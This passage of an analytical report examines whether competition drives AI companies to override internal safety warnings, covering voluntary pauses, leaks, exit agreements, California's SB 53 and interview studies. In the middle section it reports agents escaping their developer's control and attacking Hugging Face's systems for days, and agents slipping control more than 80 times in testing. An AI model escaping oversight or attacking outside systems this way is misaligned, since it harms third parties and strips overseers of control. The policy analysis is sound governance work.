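The calculation assumes that the careful company does not make the race more dangerous. If its presence hurries everyone and lowers both figures by ten percentage points, the chance with the company in the race is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%, and it gains nothing by staying. A larger effect would make its participation harmful. The calculation also assumes that the company is right about being the careful one, but several competitors may believe this about themselves and they can't all be right.

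Amodei accepts part of this objection, admitting that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top". His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place.

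There is some evidence that good practices spread. OpenAI announced its programme for outside evaluators a month after Anthropic announced its own. But the White House had already asked the industry to take such steps, so political pressure might explain OpenAI's decision as well as Anthropic's example does. Using outside evaluators is also a smaller sacrifice than stopping work on a model, so a rival may copy a company that does the first but not one that does the second.

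In each of the 2026 pauses, the company itself decided when to stop and what would count as a reason to resume, and it kept its existing products on sale. The two pauses that have ended lasted about two weeks or less. By the time Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI had paused training twice, and Amodei had called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), with Altman's support. Holding back puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its strongest competitor has recently lost several weeks as well.

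How much one company can achieve by holding back a release depends on the kind of harm. It can prevent harms that come from its own product, and the main obstacle is the money it would lose. OpenAI protected people from GPT-6.1 Astra and adult mode by not releasing them, whatever Google or Anthropic did. But if rivals will reach a capability a few months later, a single company can only decline to be first or use its lead to prepare.

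Dangers of that second kind would require the companies to slow down together. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui reported that agreement could be hard to reach. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. One limit would use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and stronger models have lower perplexity.

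Larsen, Lifland and Westover think limiting pre-training perplexity would help but prefer other measures (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses progress made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could cheat. For example, they suggest that someone could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably score badly on ordinary text. A company that suspected its rivals of such cheating would have a reason to abandon the agreement.

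Amodei instead wants a law that would let the government block the training or release of models that present an unacceptable risk. It would spare careful American companies the disadvantage of stopping while their domestic rivals continue. It would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of theirs. He therefore favours slowing down but rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

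## How warnings become public, and whether competition caused the decisions

OpenAI itself announced that its researchers' concerns had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies have less reason to publicise a warning if they launched the product anyway. Outsiders then learn about it only if an employee talks, a regulator asks questions or a lawsuit forces the company to hand over documents.

### Leaks, resignations, regulators and lawsuits

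The route a warning takes affects how soon the public hears about it and how good the evidence is.

| Route | Example | Time until publication |
|---|---|---|
| Public resignation | Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI | Days |
| Leak to a newspaper | Google's reviewers and their evaluation of Bard | A few weeks |
| Letter to a regulator | Shane Jones's complaint about Copilot Designer | Three months after his first report |
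| Documents from a lawsuit | Meta staff's emails about romantic chatbots | About two years |
| Sworn testimony | Mira Murati's account of a disputed safety review | About two and a half years |

Leaks are quick but usually anonymous. Lawsuits produce emails and testimony under oath, but often only after the company has changed or replaced the product. They also depend on somebody having a reason to sue, and Murati's account might never have become public without Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

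People who resign can use their own names, but they tend to describe a general pattern rather than a particular launch. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over security and monitoring, among other things, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices*. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week in February 2026. Resignations like these show that safety staff were unhappy, but not that a manager rejected a specific warning.

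Regulators can demand figures that no leaker has provided. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its experimental agents attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targeted something "every major AI lab" faced, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

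The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. That wording leaves open whether managers carried on after staff saw the signs, which would mean a warning was overruled, or nobody noticed them, which would be a failure of OpenAI's monitoring. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, so even a state with subpoena power may struggle to find out which happened.

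### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees faced an agreement forbidding them to criticise the company "for the rest of their lives". Even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned.

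Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat could have kept people quiet. Suppose a former researcher has $2 million in equity and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing it after talking to a reporter. The interview has an expected cost of $200,000, and the researcher's only benefit is a clear conscience.

On 23 May, less than a week after criticism of the terms became public, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreements. It said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees from the agreements. *OpenAI Fallout*,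 a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that anyone OpenAI had not released would be unable to say so. A former employee's silence could therefore mean contentment, lack of interest or a contract still in force.

How much Altman knew about the terms is disputed. In April 2025, twelve former employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, said in a declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of and involvement in the practice. Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won (*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). OpenAI did not comment directly on his claims about Altman.

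The change may have made people more willing to talk, but the Washington Post's sources on GPT-4o's hurried tests still insisted on anonymity two months later.

### Dismissals and closed teams

An employee deciding whether to speak up may also think about colleagues who lost their jobs. The former xAI engineer Devin Kim says the company fired him for raising safety concerns, and OpenAI dismissed a critic of its erotic chatbot, though it denies that her views were the reason. Nobody has proved retaliation in either case, but the cases can still discourage worried colleagues, who will not wait for a court ruling before deciding what to do.

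A company can also close the team whose job is to warn. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, a month after presenting the new Bing. The team had helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. The layoffs did not end safety review at Microsoft, which kept its separate Office of Responsible AI to set the rules.

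OpenAI broke up two teams concerned with the long-term dangers of AI: AGI Readiness and Superalignment, which Leike had co-led. Rosie Campbell belonged to AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, including the danger that a few companies would control most of the technology. She testified in Musk's lawsuit that she learned at the end of 2024 that both teams would be dissolved. According to The Mendocino Voice, members could apply for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue her work, and she left.

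One of OpenAI's directors said about 200 people there worked on safety in 2026, so the company may have moved some of this work elsewhere. But closing a team makes the record harder to interpret, because if warnings then decrease, the products may have become safer or fewer people may be looking for faults.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of "a culture of recklessness and secrecy", in the words of a New York Times article quoted by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The group published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which people from Google DeepMind also signed. Some signatories were anonymous.

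The letter asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. It also asked them to support open criticism and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

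This was true of most of the releases that staff had complained about, so an employee who reported one to the authorities would have struggled to name a law the company had broken.

### What California's law protects

California partly closed this gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

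All employees of these companies now have protection if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken SB 53, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so if a company released a model today without finishing the tests in its framework, an employee could report a breach of the law without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

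A smaller group, those responsible for handling critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken a law. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an AI system committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and neither would a cyberattack that a person ordered the model to carry out.

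Most of the best-known warnings would fall outside this second category. Bard's diving advice could have killed someone, but not 50 people in a single incident. The sexual pictures from Copilot Designer and Meta's romantic chatbots don't involve any of the listed dangers. Employees who wanted to report such problems would need to rely on another law, such as one on consumer protection.

The act also bans contracts that stop those employees from taking such concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company who can act on them, but it does not list journalists, according to the text on FindLaw. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and inform the board every quarter. OpenAI's directors had no such briefing in 2022 and reportedly learned of Microsoft's unapproved test in India from an employee's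 chance remark.

The law also does not protect contractors and outside evaluators, although companies often use them for red teaming. A panel convened by the governor had recommended covering both, but the bill's sponsors negotiated with the industry in the final weeks before it passed, and the resulting law set a high bar for whistleblowers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and a company of that size takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Employees can also sue for damages, which is a more serious threat, especially since the law shifts the burden of proof towards the company.

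The Bloomberg Government opinion article *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* nevertheless called California's protections the best of any US state. SB 53 has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

In early December 2026 there was still no public count of whistleblower reports under SB 53, so employees may have used the law many times or never. The attorney general must start publishing annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The public cannot request the individual reports, because the act exempts them from California's public-records law (LegiScan, *Bill Text*).

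In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group needed no inside information, because it could compare OpenAI's promises with what the company had published. Bonta's lawsuit over Hugging Face relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so it does not test SB 53. Kim's case does not test it either, because xAI dismissed him before the act took effect.

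### Why nobody can calculate an override rate

The known cases are a biased sample of all warnings. Some employees whose warnings were overruled stay silent out of fear or because of their contracts. Warnings that managers heeded are also often missing, because faults fixed before launch seldom make news. When a heeded warning does become public, it is often because the company chose to describe it, as Microsoft did with its image generator MAI-Image-1.

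Suppose staff at one company raise 100 warnings and managers override 20 of them. Half of the overridden warnings become public, but only 2 of the 80 that managers heeded do. The public learns of 12 warnings, and managers overrode 10 of them, or 83 percent. At a second company, managers override 60 of 100 warnings, but frightened staff reveal only 5 of those, and one of the 40 heeded warnings becomes public. The public learns of 6 warnings, and managers again overrode 83 percent of them, even though the second company's managers override warnings three times as often as the first's.

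In general,

odds of an override in the public record = true odds × (a ÷ b),

where a is the share of overridden warnings that become public and b is the share of heeded warnings that do. In the example a ÷ b is 20 at the first company and about 3.3 at the second. Nobody knows either share for a real company, so the record cannot be corrected.

Counting launches instead of warnings doesn't solve the problem. If journalists had uncovered five overrides among the nearly 2,500 reviews that Microsoft counted in a year, the known rate would be 0.2 percent, but the true rate could be higher. The known rate would also be weak evidence of how Microsoft treats warnings, since some products may have prompted a dozen warnings and others none.

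Warnings that turned out to be wrong are probably missing from the public record too. Journalists investigating a scandal look for people who predicted it, and have little reason to look for a tester who predicted a disaster that never came. One false alarm that did become public was the later finding that GPT-4o might be dangerously persuasive, which OpenAI attributed to a flawed test. If many others stay hidden, the record makes safety staff look better at predicting harm than they are, and makes their managers look more foolish than they are.

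Even the four named witnesses come from one group, the twelve former employees behind the 2025 court brief. Jacob Hilton commented on Microsoft's test in India, William Saunders on rushed safety work, Steven Adler on missing tests of retrained models, and Campbell on OpenAI's commercial turn. They may well be right, but the public has heard much less from safety staff who were satisfied and stayed.

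Lawsuits also make some companies look worse than others. OpenAI and Meta had to produce testimony or internal messages in court, so the public knows more about their internal disagreements than about those at companies nobody has sued. The number of known cases at each company therefore partly reflects how many lawsuits it has faced.

### What interviews with staff have found

Academic researchers avoid some of these problems by interviewing staff who are not involved in a scandal. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. Their employers ranged in size from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. Four of the interviews were with machine-learning staff who had no responsibility for ethics. An employee who raises a problem may bear the consequences alone, a risk the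 study's subtitle refers to as the "individualization of risk".

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) drew on interviews at eight technology companies. The researchers searched LinkedIn for participants with job titles such as "responsible AI". They included both people who currently held such a job and people who had held one in the previous three years, because the teams were "organizationally precarious" and turnover was high.

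These studies also have a selection problem. Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges, so people with complaints may have been more willing to take part. Neither study interviewed a random sample of staff or followed a set of launches from the first warning to the final decision.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys, with an average of 201. Only two included a controlled experiment. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though its findings are unflattering to the industry.

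More than 120 of the studies, about three-quarters, mentioned that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff had to fit their tests into schedules set by product teams and sometimes had time for only a superficial check. Many papers described managers resisting the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. However, the number of papers is not the number of companies involved, and each paper counts once, however many launches its participants complained about.

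The review also found improvements. Before 2023, staff often tested for unfair bias on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Later studies more often describe regular procedures, specialised jobs and written policies. Companies made these changes during the race that followed ChatGPT, so competition did not stop them from building up their reviews, though they may still have kept reviewers from delaying a launch. Most of this research concerns fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions, so it may not apply to a laboratory testing models for bioweapons risks.

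Comparisons of companies' published safety frameworks have a different limitation. They measure what a company has promised, which can differ from what its managers do shortly before a launch.

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) studies public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concludes that competition can weaken ethical oversight even at companies with well-developed rules. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company formally has ethical oversight but the reviewers have little influence on decisions.

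The design cannot establish this, because Frimpong chose companies that had both strong competitive pressure and a documented controversy. To learn whether pressure matters, he would also need companies that faced less of it and companies that had no such controversy. He was also the only person to classify the evidence, and he used no interviews or internal records. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI but still treated Microsoft as support for his theory because it faced the same pressures. He presents the study as a way to develop a theory, which is a fair description.

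### Competition and its rivals as explanations

Managers might override warnings for reasons that have little to do with competitors. The company may be badly run, its reviewers may lack power, or its executives may want more users regardless of what competitors do or believe the risk is small. These explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | When overrides should happen | At companies under less pressure | With no rival launch in view |
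|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Around rivals' launches, and more often after ChatGPT | Less often | Rarely |
| Management disorder | At any time | Just as often | Just as often, frequently through skipped steps and lost messages |
| Weak review | At any time | Depends on the reviewers' power | Just as often |
| Pursuit of user growth | When a warning threatens a popular feature | Less often only if they care less about growth | Just as often |
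| Honest disagreement | When the evidence is unclear | Just as often, with managers sometimes the more cautious side | Just as often |

Google is the best case for using timing to test whether competition caused the decisions. In 2022 some employees were frustrated that managers would not release the company's chatbot. By March 2023 managers were pushing to release a chatbot over two reviewers' objections. The main change in those few months was the arrival of ChatGPT. Google's principles and its review group had barely changed, so disorder and weak review cannot easily explain the reversal.

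ChatGPT may also have changed what Google's managers believed about the risk. They had expected the public to react harshly to a chatbot's mistakes, but millions of people enjoyed ChatGPT even though it made many. A manager could sincerely conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. But competition better explains the 100-day deadline, because a change of mind about the risk does not require anyone to hurry.

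Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2019 to 2021 in which staff already complained that fast-moving, profit-driven companies neglected responsible AI. The race after ChatGPT cannot have caused those complaints, which weakens competition as an explanation. But technology companies also competed before November 2022, so the early studies do not rule out commercial pressure in general.

Companies under less pressure are hard to find for comparison. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups have more trouble than large companies getting support for responsible-AI work. Competition could explain this, since start-ups are often fighting to survive, but so could weak review, since they also tend to lack dedicated review teams. Comparing start-ups of similar size, with and without a close competitor, would help to separate the two explanations.

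OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that strong competition does not always lead a company to override internal warnings. OpenAI's procedures had become stricter since April 2025, when it set aside its testers' doubts. But the political climate had also become stricter, and the Hugging Face attack had made the danger harder to dismiss, so the two decisions don't prove that better review caused the delay.

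Competition explains decisions least well when there was no apparent rival launch to respond to, as with the April 2025 update, Microsoft's slow response to Jones and Meta's romantic chatbots. The pursuit of user growth better explains the update and Meta's chatbots. But growth and competition overlap, because users a company fails to attract may go to its rivals.

Disorder is a good explanation for skipped reviews and lost warnings. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's alleged dishonesty, and described "repeated crisis events" caused by his behaviour. At X, safety staff struggled to find anyone at xAI responsible for Grok. But disorder should cause accidental delays as well as accidental launches, and it does not explain why managers at Google and OpenAI refused clear requests for more time.

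Honest disagreement is harder to test, because managers who want to launch have a motive to believe that the product is safe. But people do sincerely disagree. In one survey that Deng and colleagues describe, AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while members of the public were more inclined to prioritize safety and privacy. If honest disagreement were the whole explanation, managers should fairly often be more cautious than their staff. Google's managers were more cautious in 2022, and Meta's employees asked for faster approvals in January 2023. Few later examples are known, though newspapers rarely want stories from employees who think their boss is too careful.

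Competition and weak internal review can also act together. Suppose managers want to override 20 of every 100 warnings when they have no close rival, and 60 when they have one. At a company whose reviewers stop half of these attempts, a close rival raises overrides from 10 to 30. At a company whose reviewers stop 95 percent, it raises them from 1 to 3. Competition triples overrides at both companies, but it adds 20 at the first and only 2 at the second. It would be equally reasonable to blame the rival or the weak review for the extra overrides at the first company.

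Researchers could separate these effects using companies' own records. They would need the length of each safety review before and after ChatGPT, both for chatbots and for products that ChatGPT did not threaten. If reviews fell from 30 days to 15 for chatbots and from 30 to 27 for the other products, the general trend would account for 3 days and competition for roughly the other 12. They would also need to know what the reviewers recommended and whether managers followed their advice. No company has published such data.
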